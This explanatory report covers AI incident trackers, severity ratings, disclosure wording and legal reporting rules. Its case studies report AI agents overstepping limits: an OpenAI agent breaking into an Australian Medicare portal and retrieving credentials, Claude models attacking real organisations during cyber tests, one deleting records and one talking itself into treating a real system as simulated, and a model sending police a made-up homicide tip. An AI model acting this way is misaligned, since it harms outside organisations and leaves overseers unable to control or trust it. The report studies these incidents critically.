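The fourth tracker, the MIT AI Incident Tracker, adds severity ratings to incidents from the AI Incident Database. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) reports that it held 1,498 incidents as of June 2026. Each incident gets three ratings from 0 to 5 for each of ten kinds of harm (physical, infrastructure, property, financial, environmental, malicious content, differential treatment, civil rights, democracy and privacy): one for direct harm, one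 for indirect harm that follows from it, and one for harm that the rater infers from the description.

In the invented clinic example, a missed appointment would be a direct harm, and an illness caught late as a result would be an indirect harm. If no report mentioned the illness but the rater thought it likely, it would be an inferred harm. Keeping the inferred ratings separate lets a reader see which part of the severity comes from the reports and which part is a guess.

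Giudici and colleagues treat the ratings as ordinal. A 4 is worse than a 2 but not necessarily twice as bad, so an average of several ratings has no clear meaning. They instead adapted the Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality, to measure how concentrated the ratings are. Environmental and infrastructure harms were among those that scored highest, but they are not necessarily the worst harms on average, because a kind of harm can score high when its ratings are very unevenly spread.

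### How press wording becomes data

In *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, Ledford (2025) examined how well two of these trackers, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor, could inform policy on work. He found that in 2024 the monitor took each event's headline and summary from whichever news site covering it had the most web traffic. If that site wrote "rogue" or "glitch", the monitor could therefore repeat the word in its title, even if ten smaller outlets had described the event more carefully.

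He searched 721 incidents in the AI Incident Database for words such as "hiring", "firing" and "workplace", read the results and judged that 57 concerned labour. Fewer than a third of the news reports attached to those 57 contained any of his search words. Most reporters had not presented the events as labour stories. For example, some reporters covering Amazon's experimental recruiting tool, which ranked women lower, blamed sexist training data, while others described the tool as better than human judgment. A policymaker who searches for harm to workers will find the case only if at least one reporter treated it as a labour story and an editor filed that report.

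The amount of coverage matters as well as its wording. The OECD's monitor listed 600 US incidents that affected workers, covered by 6,744 news reports. It classified 35 percent of these incidents as future threats, compared with 25 percent of all its incidents. For workers in arts, entertainment and recreation, the share was 70 percent. Ledford suggests that entertainment may look riskier than other industries only because events such as the Hollywood strikes were heavily reported.

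In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The prime minister said that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage", and *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) specified that the agent had opened public and non-public files. But the headline of SBS News' report on the prime minister's announcement, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026), could suggest to readers that the agent reached patients' records.

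If the OECD's monitor still used the rule Ledford described, and the SBS story had the most traffic, the monitor would title the incident "hacked Medicare". An editor at the AI Incident Database would probably insert "reportedly", even though a head of government had confirmed the event. On the MIT scale, the direct privacy rating should be 0 on these facts, but a cautious rater might enter a higher rating under inferred harm because of the words "at this stage". All three labels would be defensible under the trackers' own rules, but together they would make one event look like three different incidents.

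Trackers can also influence the wording of press reports. In early 2026 a post on the database's blog contained the line "Deepfake-enabled fraud is now a default business model". Four days later, the Guardian ran the headline "Deepfake fraud taking place on an industrial scale, study finds". Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe this sequence in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* and point out that the "study" was an informal blog post. A later post on the same blog, Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026), is more careful with its numbers. It counts 148 new incident numbers from May to July, up from Atherton's count of 109 for the previous three months. The editors do not add incidents in the order they happen, so the increase may reflect their workload as much as any real rise in incidents.

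### Counts against severity

Abraham and colleagues asked whether such counts can show that a risk is growing. They chose self-driving cars because California requires companies testing them to report every collision within ten days and the miles driven each year. Researchers therefore have a record that doesn't depend on journalists, which almost no other area of AI has.

From 2019 to early 2025, the AI Incident Database recorded 0 to 4 self-driving incidents a month, while California recorded as many as 22 collisions a month. The correlation between the two counts was only 0.12, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. Shifting one series by up to six months to allow for slow reporting raised the correlation only to 0.20, which chance could explain.

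The researchers then weighted 75 incidents, from 2014 to 2025, by severity. A negligible incident counted as 1, a minor one as 3, a substantial one as 10 and a severe one as 50. The data held 33 negligible incidents, 39 minor, 3 substantial and none severe, so the weighted total is:

33 × 1 + 39 × 3 + 3 × 10 = 180

Three of the 75 incidents therefore make up a sixth of the total, and the trend depends heavily on when they happened. The monthly count was flat, while the weighted series rose slightly (p = 0.078, not quite statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level). The two series had a correlation of 0.47. Over the four years with mileage data, incidents per mile driven fell, though not reliably.

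Whether the number of incidents looks flat depends on the statistical model. In a second model, better suited to small counts, it grew by about 44 percent every 37 months. A company could use this database to cite the falling rate per mile, and a critic could use it to cite the rising severity.

The severity ratings are questionable because the researchers took them from a field that records an incident's impact on national security. In that field, Tesla's alleged misrepresentation of its driver-assistance features was rated substantial, while the fatal crashes involving a Tesla in 2016 and an Uber test car in 2018 can have been rated no higher than minor. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the field seems to reflect regulatory or social impact rather than physical harm.

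The third substantial incident occurred in October 2023, when a driverless Cruise taxi hit a pedestrian. It appears in more of these records than most incidents do.

| Record | What it contains |
|---|---|
| AI Incident Database, title | the taxi "reportedly struck and dragged a pedestrian 20 feet" |
| Severity field used by Abraham and colleagues | "Substantial", the third of four levels |
| General Motors' filings | enough detail to identify the accident, and the $478 million adjustment |
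| Monthly count from the AI Incident Database | higher after Cruise stopped driving |
| California's collision reports | Cruise collisions near zero after it stopped |

The title describes what happened to the pedestrian, while the company's figure measures what the accident and its aftermath cost Cruise. The last two rows contradict each other because the database's count followed the news coverage, which surged when Cruise suspended its service. Anyone who judged the suspension by that count would conclude that it had made things worse. Abraham and colleagues also list the accident under January 2023 in their severity analysis, which could put one of the three heaviest incidents nine months too early.

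### How often raters agree

Researchers usually measure inter-rater agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches that would happen by luck. If *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which two raters agree and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance, then:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

Abraham and colleagues compared the two records of self-driving cars by sorting each month into one of six phases, from no known incidents through rapid growth to a rare and controlled problem, once with the press-based data and once with California's reports. The phases matched in 15.3 percent of months, against 9.7 percent expected by chance, so kappa was (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097), or 0.062. Part of the mismatch arises because the press-based database also covers incidents outside California and crashes of cars with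 a human driver in charge. Even so, the low agreement suggests that news coverage is a poor guide to the state of a risk.

Two raters agree much more when they read the same text and sort it by type. Allmendinger and colleagues had two AI models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, classify incidents. The models agreed with a kappa of 0.88 to 0.90 on the type of risk, but only 0.66 to 0.84 on which organisation had deployed the system. Two models from one company may well make the same mistakes, but a human rater also agreed closely with Opus on a sample of 100 incidents, with a kappa of 0.92.

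Chincholikar and Chawla had a second coder sort 68 incidents into their four tiers, and the two coders' agreement had a kappa of 0.73. The coders agreed well on the first, third and fourth tiers but not at all on the second, which covers legal consequences. The first coder had put three incidents there, and the second put them in three different tiers. After a review, one of the three moved up to the first tier, so the number of identified incidents is four or five.

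None of these tests covers severity. Giudici and colleagues warn that severity scores in trackers may be inconsistent, and that raters may disagree because they have incomplete information. Of the 307 severity ratings in the filings study, 40 came from an outside classification. Chincholikar and Chawla assigned the other 267 themselves, without a full second rating, so their comparison of severe and limited incidents relies mostly on labels that nobody has independently checked.

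## Cases in which the first account was late, incomplete or revised

Severity ratings depend on the account available at the time, and the first public account is often the least accurate. Someone who rated the Cruise accident of October 2023 from the company's first statement would have known only about the collision. They would have learned three weeks later that the taxi had also dragged the woman it hit along the street.

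A first account may fall short because of mild wording, an omission, late notice or honest uncertainty. To tell which, one has to compare each statement with what its writers knew on the day they made it. Outsiders can rarely do this, but in a few cases investigators, courts, parliaments or the companies themselves have published enough to make it possible.

### Cruise and the missing 20 feet

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was running driverless taxis in San Francisco. At about 9:30 pm on 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman crossing the street and threw her in front of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman trapped underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

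Cruise's first statement to reporters blamed the other car, whose driver had fled, and said the taxi "braked aggressively to minimize the impact". This was accurate, but the statement left out that the taxi had dragged the pedestrian after first stopping. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before Cruise staff met officials on the afternoon of 3 October. The staff had planned to play a video of the crash without describing it. Poor internet connections interrupted the video in some meetings, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. Cruise also kept giving reporters the shorter account after it knew about the dragging.

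California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said it had seen the video only up to the first stop and had learned of the rest from another agency. Cruise maintained it had shown the whole video. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a driver, partly because it believed the company had misrepresented the safety of its cars. Cruise published a fuller account the same day, in which the taxi ended up "pulling the individual forward approximately 20 feet". The company halted driverless service nationwide two days later, and its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned in November.

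Cruise was penalized for incomplete reporting, not for the crash. California's utilities regulator settled for $112,500. In September 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration imposed a $1.5 million penalty because Cruise's written crash reports had omitted the dragging. That November, Cruise admitted to the Justice Department that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine under a deferred prosecution agreement. The three penalties total about $2.1 million, less than half a percent of the $478 million adjustment that General Motors recorded for restructuring the business. Losing its permits probably hurt Cruise far more than the fines did.

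The dragging came to light late because Cruise left it out of its first statement. "Pulling the individual forward" is a euphemism for dragging, but Cruise used it only once the fact was coming out anyway, and the phrase still included the distance. Uncertainty doesn't excuse the omission either, given how many employees knew by the next day. Motive is harder to judge. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators and did not find that staff had set out to deceive them, which is hard to reconcile with what Cruise later admitted to prosecutors. Whatever the motive, one more sentence in the first statement, saying that the car had dragged the pedestrian, would have prevented most of the trouble.

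### The Post Office's search for a "non-emotive" word

The best-known search for a milder word for a software fault concerned Horizon, an accounting system that did not use AI. The British Post Office began installing Horizon, supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches in 1999. When the system showed that money was missing, the Post Office often held the sub-postmaster, the self-employed person who ran the branch, responsible. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that involved Horizon data.

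In July 2013 the forensic accountants Second Sight were about to publish interim findings that described defects in the Post Office's software affecting 76 branches. The Post Office's chief executive, Paula Vennells, asked her husband for a "non-emotive" word for computer bugs, glitches and defects. He suggested "exception or anomaly", and she passed this on to colleagues. The public learned of the exchange in May 2024, when a public inquiry questioned her about it.

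Replacing "bug" with "anomaly" changes the meaning as well as softening the tone. A "bug" is a fault in the software, while an "anomaly" is only something odd in the accounts, which a dishonest or careless sub-postmaster could have caused. For sub-postmasters accused of theft, the dispute was about whether the software was at fault.

Even so, the word did not cause most of the harm, because most of the convictions came before 2013. For years, the Post Office told courts that Horizon was reliable while people inside the Post Office and Fujitsu knew of faults. Shortly before the trial of Seema Misra, a sub-postmaster, in October 2010, a Post Office lawyer received a document about a bug that could make branch accounts show the wrong balance. Notes from a meeting about the bug listed the risks if it became widely known, including a loss of confidence in Horizon and the effect on legal cases.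 The jury did not hear about the bug, and Misra went to prison while pregnant.

A week after Second Sight's findings came out, the barrister Simon Clarke advised the Post Office that a Fujitsu engineer who had given expert evidence for the prosecution had failed to tell courts about bugs he knew of. The Post Office did not give that advice to the people it had helped convict until 2020, after the High Court had ruled in December 2019 that Horizon contained bugs, errors and defects that could cause shortfalls. Parliament quashed the remaining convictions in May 2024. The inquiry's first report, in July 2025, found that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the affair.

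Concealment and denial caused this delay. The email is evidence of the Post Office's attitude, since an organisation that had accepted its software was faulty would have had less need for the word. A style guide would not have been enough, because Misra would still have gone to prison if the Post Office had written "bug" in every press release but kept the 2010 document from the defence.

### OpenAI and the Medicare statistics portal

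The OpenAI agent that got into Australia's Medicare statistics portal was trying to answer a research question about government spending on medicines for skin conditions. Almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, tabled in the Australian parliament on 23 November, show how news of the incident spread. Most of the times given below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a reconstruction based on those documents.

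| Stage | Date in 2026 | Days since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Agent gets into the portal | 18 June (early on 19 June in Canberra) | |
| OpenAI has a written record of it | by 12 August | at most 55 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 10 September | at least 29 |
| Agency staff read the email | 11 September | 1 |
| Prime minister tells the public | 24 September | 13 |

Confusion between these dates affected press coverage almost at once. The first version of the Associated Press story, which survives as ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), put the breach on 18 July, which would have made OpenAI's notice 54 days late instead of 84. The copy in Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) has the right date and a closing note on what changed.

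OpenAI sent its email at 2:42 am Canberra time to an address where Services Australia, which runs Medicare, collects security tips from the public. In the email, as quoted by Information Age, OpenAI reported a "security vulnerability" and said one of its models had "identified a way" to give the server instructions without an account or password. It said the model had read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created "a small test file". OpenAI said it had found "no evidence" that the model had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials, and it offered a briefing and supporting evidence.

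OpenAI's email read much like those security researchers send to organisations when they have found a weakness and want to help. The text included the fact that OpenAI's own model had found the weakness and already used it, which was enough to show that this case was different. But the email presented the flaw in the agency's server as the news, and the intrusion only as how OpenAI had learned of it.

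Services Australia handled OpenAI's email as a tip about a flaw. Staff found the email in a "daily sweep" of the inbox almost 36 hours after it arrived. After the weekend they began checking whether the flaw was real, and the agency's security chief told other executives about "a potential vulnerability". Staff confirmed the flaw on 15 September and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber security agency, that day, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), which relays reporting by the Guardian. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived. Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September, 12 days after receiving the offer of a briefing.

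This is the closest any of these cases comes to showing that wording, or at least framing, changed what officials did. The evidence is only suggestive. An agency would have to check any stranger's claim about its servers, and an email announcing that a famous company's AI had broken in might have looked like a hoax. The choice of address also accounts for some of the effect that one might attribute to the wording. A phone call to the agency's security chief in the same mild language would surely have brought a faster response.

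Much of the press coverage concerned the email's tone. TechRadar put it in a headline, *OpenAI's AI accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful*. *Here's the Email You Get When an OpenAI Model Hacks Your Organization* (Landymore, 2026) dwelt on the sign-off, "best", although a sterner one would not have got the email read any sooner.

The substance of the email deserved more attention, because part of it was wrong. The email said OpenAI had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. Eighteen days later, on 28 September, the company's apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), said the model had "retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files". "No evidence" was presumably an honest report of an unfinished review, but readers tend to take the phrase to mean "no". OpenAI used it again in the apology, about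 medical records, this time adding "to date", according to *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026). That statement may well hold up, and the Australian government has also said that no personal information was accessed. Still, the error in the first statement is a good reason for companies to say how much they have checked when they report finding no evidence.

OpenAI said it delayed because it wanted to give agencies a full account once its investigation was complete. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) quotes the company's concession that it "should have shared preliminary findings sooner". The first notice came after at least 29 days and was still inaccurate.

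The public argument was about when and how the company gave notice. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that it had taken "way too long" and that the manner of the notification was also unacceptable. OpenAI first said publicly that "our models took actions we did not intend". Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, was blunter about the agent but milder about the damage, saying that it had "scaled the fence" but that the fence was not very high and the information was "not particularly sensitive".

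The government closed the portal and moved its data. It also ordered a rapid review of whether AI companies should have to report such events, and an inquiry into whether OpenAI could face criminal charges and why Australia's own agencies had noticed nothing. OpenAI promised support for the affected agencies, money for cyber defences and an Australian task force, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026). These responses followed from undisputed facts, so a harsher first email probably would not have changed them much, except by starting them sooner.

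Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised again before a parliamentary committee on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026) reported that the company conceded it had botched its handling of the incident. However, Kwon's statement, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), described the models as having accessed websites "in ways they were not directed to", whereas the September wording was "in ways they were not authorised to".

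"Not authorised" is close to the language of computer crime, and Albanese had said on 24 September that an inquiry would examine possible criminal charges, so a lawyer might well prefer "not directed". But OpenAI wrote "not authorised" four days after he said this. Elsewhere in the same apology, the company wrote of actions that "we had not authorised", meaning its own permission and not Australia's. It may have changed the word just to make that clearer. No public evidence shows why the wording changed.

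Most of the Medicare delay was late notice. Roughly the first 55 days were due to a failure of monitoring, and the next 29 to a decision to delay notice. The last two weeks were due partly to officials and partly to the choice of inbox. Uncertainty explains why the first email was incomplete but does not excuse sending it late, because OpenAI knew enough in mid-August to tell the agency which page to look at.

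Some incidents never lead to a notice because of how they are labelled. OpenAI found that its agents had also been active on the websites of three other Australian agencies. At one of them, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the agents tried to get past access controls and failed. Smalley and Greig report that OpenAI did not think this met its criterion for disclosure, because the activity "seemed consistent with public access". That wording describes the data the agents obtained but not what they attempted, so a near miss was not counted.

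Google similarly relied on a label when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 without a model card, the usual summary of a model's safety tests. It explained the missing card by calling the release "experimental", and published the card about three weeks later.

### Anthropic's first reading and its withdrawal

Anthropic's account of its security tests changed from mild to severe, as critics of euphemism would predict, and the record is good enough to show why.

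On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching its own test records and stopped its cyber evaluations. By the next day it had found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into the real systems of outside organisations. It notified the organisations on 27 July, though it could reach only two of them, and neither had noticed anything. It published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July.

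The tests required a model to break into a made-up company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding with the firm that built the tests. Anthropic concluded that the incidents were "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that runs a model during a test). On this reading, the models attacked real companies because they thought the companies were part of the tests.

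Anthropic softened its account of the cause, but in the same post it disclosed facts that counted against it. One model, Claude Opus 4.7, had recognised that its target was real and carried on. Another, Claude Mythos 5, had noted in its reasoning that publishing a malicious software package would be "NOT okay" if the internet were real. It then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated and published the package, which 15 real systems ran. Anthropic used mild wording for this attack on strangers' computers, writing that the lengths Mythos 5 went to "fall short of ideal behavior".

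On 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents to a failure of operational security "as well as two alignment issues", which it called motivated reasoning and recklessness. It did not expressly retract what the company had written in July. Anthropic did that in September, writing in a long technical assessment that "we should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed", because the only evidence had been the models' own statements about their beliefs.

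| | 30 July | September |
|---|---|---|
| Main explanation | a misconfigured test | biased reasoning and recklessness in the models |
| Why Mythos 5 went ahead | it believed the setting was simulated | it discounted clear evidence that the setting was real |
| The research model that stopped | a reason for "cautious optimism" | perhaps a "lucky outcome" |
| What Opus 4.7 did with data | gained access to a database with several hundred rows | downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records |
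| Number found | three incidents, six runs | four incidents, seven runs |

Much of the change came from new experiments. Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from points within the original record and edited the evidence it saw. When the edits made it clearer that the setting was real, the model became more likely to mention possible harm but kept attacking, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed single pieces of that evidence to fresh copies of the model, which were much more likely to recognise them as signs of a real system. The model's belief that the setting was not real is a poor excuse for the attack, because it held that belief only when doing so suited the task.

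The same method undermined the most reassuring part of the July account, which was that the internal research model had stopped its attack when it realised its target was real. Anthropic had taken this as a sign that newer models behave better, but in most of the reruns the model continued its attack.

Uncertainty explains much, but not all, of the July wording. Nobody could have run these experiments in the six days between the finding and the post. But Anthropic already knew that Opus 4.7 had attacked a company it recognised as real, which hardly fits the explanation that the models mistook real companies for props. That favourable explanation also appeared in a list of ways Anthropic's incidents differed from OpenAI's, a comparison in which a company has an obvious interest in coming off better. Reporting the deletion of records required no interpretation of a model's mind, but the July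 post does not mention it. It is unclear whether Anthropic had noticed the deletion by then.

OpenAI made the same kind of mistake that month about its agents' motive for attacking Hugging Face. A model's motive is the hardest part of an incident to establish, but companies are tempted to announce one because people want a reason. Both companies would have done better to report what the models did and leave the reason for later.

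The label "motivated reasoning" in August became the slightly gentler "biased reasoning" in September, but the definition became harsher, so a reader who compared only the labels would think the account had softened. Under the August definition, the models "may have interpreted" evidence in a way that let them keep their belief. Under the September definition, they interpreted it selectively "in ways that favor justifying their actions".

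Anthropic also needed outside help to complete its account. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, reported incidents from its own testing, including one in which an agent used fake identities. AISI did not name the model, but a researcher at CivAI, a California non-profit, told the news agency AAP that it appeared to be Anthropic's. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the incident "underscores the need for a broader conversation" about safe testing. By the end of August, Anthropic wrote plainly that Mythos 5 had taken "a series of unauthorized actions on the live internet".

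### Six runs out of 141,006

Anthropic's July post gives both the number of bad runs and the number of runs it reviewed, which is more than most disclosures offer:

6 / 141,006 ≈ 0.00004, or about one run in 23,500

This figure measures something much narrower than the chance that Claude will attack a real company. The 141,006 runs were those in which Claude could have obtained internet access, as far as Anthropic could tell. In most of them, the model presumably found its intended target and had no reason to look elsewhere. To judge how dangerous the models were, a reader would need the number of runs in which the internet was open and the intended target was missing or out of reach. The July post does not give that number, which must be far smaller than 141,006.

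In September, Anthropic built simulated versions of the situation that Mythos 5 had faced. The model took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. These figures are imperfect because the models were in a simulation and said so. Even so, readers would get very different impressions of the company's models from "80 percent" and "one in 23,500."

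After finding that its first search had missed some records, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million. It confirmed the four incidents, which involved seven runs in total, and found nothing else as severe. Seven in 481 million is about one in 69 million, a rate some 2,900 times lower than July's, although Anthropic now knew of more attacks and judged them more serious. The wider search was the right thing to do, and Anthropic did not publish that fraction, but anyone can calculate it, and it would make the incidents seem reassuringly rare.

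The number of runs is also a poor measure of harm. A single run of Mythos 5 put its package on 15 systems, while four runs of Opus 4.7 all attacked the same company. Counting by organisation, system or run gives different totals, but the choice doesn't change the harm to the organisation whose records disappeared.

### "Unintended model actions" and the Philadelphia police

In its September search, Anthropic looked for signs that a model had reached the internet, and it reported "no other cases of similar or worse severity". This would have been true even if the search had found the false homicide tip, because Anthropic later rated its October cases as significantly less severe than the earlier ones. When a company reports only incidents at least as bad as its worst known ones, readers may not notice that less severe incidents could have been left out.

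The title of the October report described the cases as "unintended model actions". OpenAI had used nearly the same words for the Medicare incident two weeks earlier. "Unintended" is accurate about the company, which did not intend the model to submit a fictional witness's story to a murder inquiry. But the word does not show whether the model acted deliberately. The model composed the story and submitted it on purpose, in so far as a model does anything on purpose. After its September assessment, Anthropic had good reason to know that readers might take "unintended" to mean accidental, so "actions we did not authorise" would have been a little better.

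In their reply, the police referred to "fabricated information" and complained about the delay, which corrected the summary on both the falsehood and the timing. Anthropic's report included the full text of the tip, so the police drew attention to a fact already disclosed. An affected party can do this only after it has been told.

Anthropic took nine days to tell the Philadelphia police department about the tip on its website. In July it had notified the organisations it could reach within three days of identifying the break-ins. Perhaps it ranked the later cases lower, or perhaps it had many more websites to sort through. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic told the Australian inquiry on 6 October that its review had found no unauthorised interactions with Australian government systems. By then it had known about the Philadelphia tip for eight days, and it told the department the next day.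 The statement to the inquiry may have been accurate, and the committee was asking about Australia, but a member could still have come away with too favourable a view.

Mild wording made the summary less informative, but the delay came from late detection and late notice.

### Provisional wording and dated corrections

Companies can fairly say that early statements will contain hedges and mistakes because they are made before the facts are in. If the press and regulators treat each later correction as proof of a cover-up, the safest course for a company is to wait until it is certain, and the Medicare case shows the harm this can do. Anthropic could have kept its July reading and let METR, which it had invited to investigate, overturn it months later or not at all. Instead, it published the case against that reading first. Treating that as concealment would punish companies for doing what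 critics have asked for.

Some errors in an early notice also do more damage than others. The organisations that Anthropic contacted on 27 July needed to know which system was involved, on which dates, and what the model had touched. They could check their systems whatever Anthropic believed about the model's state of mind. OpenAI's mistake about credentials was worse, though it was only one word in a short email, because an agency that thinks its credentials are safe may not change them. A company that knows only part of the story can therefore send the date and the system at once, say that it hasn't yet checked the extent of the access, and leave out the cause.

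One condition of this defence is that the hedge is attached to the uncertain claim. Anthropic wrote at the top of its July post that it "reflects our current understanding". That caveat applied equally to every sentence, so readers couldn't tell from it that the count of runs was fairly solid while the explanation was a guess. Cruise's first statement can't be defended as provisional, because it left out that the car had dragged a pedestrian 20 feet, which 100 of the company's employees knew.

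The correction also has to reach people who read the original. Anthropic promised in July to update the post if any details changed. The update note, dated 3 August, corrects the name of the evaluation in which OpenAI's incident occurred. The withdrawal of the post's main conclusion is in a separate, far longer document, so someone who follows an old link to the post will still find the "operational failure" reading, with a note that makes the page look up to date. The Associated Press's one-line correction of a date was much more useful, at least to readers of the corrected copy.

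If Stanley and Neck's results apply to AI incident disclosures, even a prompt and visible correction will not fully undo a mild first impression, and a company will benefit slightly from that impression even when it corrects the account in good faith. This is a reason to choose the plainer of two equally supported words in the first notice, but not to delay the notice.

OpenAI has argued that the industry lacks a standard for disclosing incidents of unintended model behavior, according to Fortune (2026). In September it announced its own framework. A shared standard would help with borderline cases such as the failed attempts at the Australian health institute, where a company now decides alone whether an event is worth reporting. It would not have been enough for Cruise, because the company was already under a federal order to report its crashes and still filed reports that left out the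 dragging.

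## How legal definitions sort incidents

Regulators could penalise Cruise for leaving the dragging out of its crash reports because a federal order already required the company to file them. Most AI developers are under no such order and have to report a failure only if it fits a definition in some statute. In California, a developer has 15 days to tell the state about an event that meets the definition of a "critical safety incident". Calling an event an "unintended action" triggers no deadline, because the phrase appears in none of the laws discussed here. A legal label can therefore affect the response to an incident far more directly than a label in a news story. However, the company itself usually has to decide whether the legal label applies, before any official has seen the facts.

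The United States has no general federal duty to disclose AI incidents. According to the Reuters guide *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026), a company that finds alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear obligation to tell the public unless the behaviour involves a data breach, affects investors or harms consumers. Listed companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. That rule concerns attacks on the company's own systems, so it would cover a listed victim but probably not a company whose model carried out the attack. OpenAI and Hugging Face were both private in July, so the rule did not apply to either.

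### Definitions and deadlines

Three US states and the European Union have reporting rules written for developers of the most powerful AI models.

| Rule | Label | What counts | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | critical safety incident | four listed events | 15 days from discovery | in force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | critical safety incident | the same four events | 72 hours from a determination or a reasonable belief that one occurred | from January 2027 |
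| Illinois, SB 315 | critical safety incident | the same four events | 72 hours from having grounds for a reasonable belief | from January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | serious incident | four listed kinds of harm | "without undue delay" | duty since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| EU code of practice | serious incident | the same harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | voluntary |

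All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers "frontier models", which it defines by the amount of computing power that went into training them. It counts the following as critical safety incidents:

- Somebody gains access to, alters or steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and this results in death or bodily injury.
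- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk".

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

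According to an analysis by the California Assembly, amendments narrowed some categories of critical safety incident to those that actually caused harm. Part of a broader version remains in the act's whistleblower protections, where stealing a model's weights counts even if it leads only to property damage. A theft that cost a company millions could therefore be a critical safety incident for deciding which employees the act protects, but not one that the company has to report.

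The states' reporting periods also start at different points. California allows 15 days from "discovering" the critical safety incident, so a company that has seen worrying logs but filed them as "anomalous activity" could argue that it has not discovered one yet. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* rules out that argument by starting its 72-hour period when the developer learns enough facts to support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, whatever its staff call the event. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same test.

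All three states ask for the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies and "a short and plain statement" describing it. They do not ask for a severity level, or for the developer to separate what it knows from what it suspects. They allow amended reports, which protects a company that reports early and turns out to be wrong. The reports are exempt from public records laws, and the states will publish only anonymised totals, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois, so the public will still learn about most incidents in the company's own words.

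Illinois adds a requirement for an annual independent audit from 2028, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes as a first in the US. The audit covers the section of the act on safety frameworks, which must describe how the company identifies critical safety incidents. The duty to report incidents is in a different section, so the auditor need not check whether the company reported everything it should have.

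In the EU, a serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to one of these harms:

- death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The wording is close to the OECD's, except that the clause on rights omits the word "serious". Read literally, it would cover a single discriminatory decision. The European Commission's draft guidance of September 2025 narrows the clause to infringements that significantly interfere with protected rights on a large scale, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) considered the legal definition abstract until this guidance appeared.

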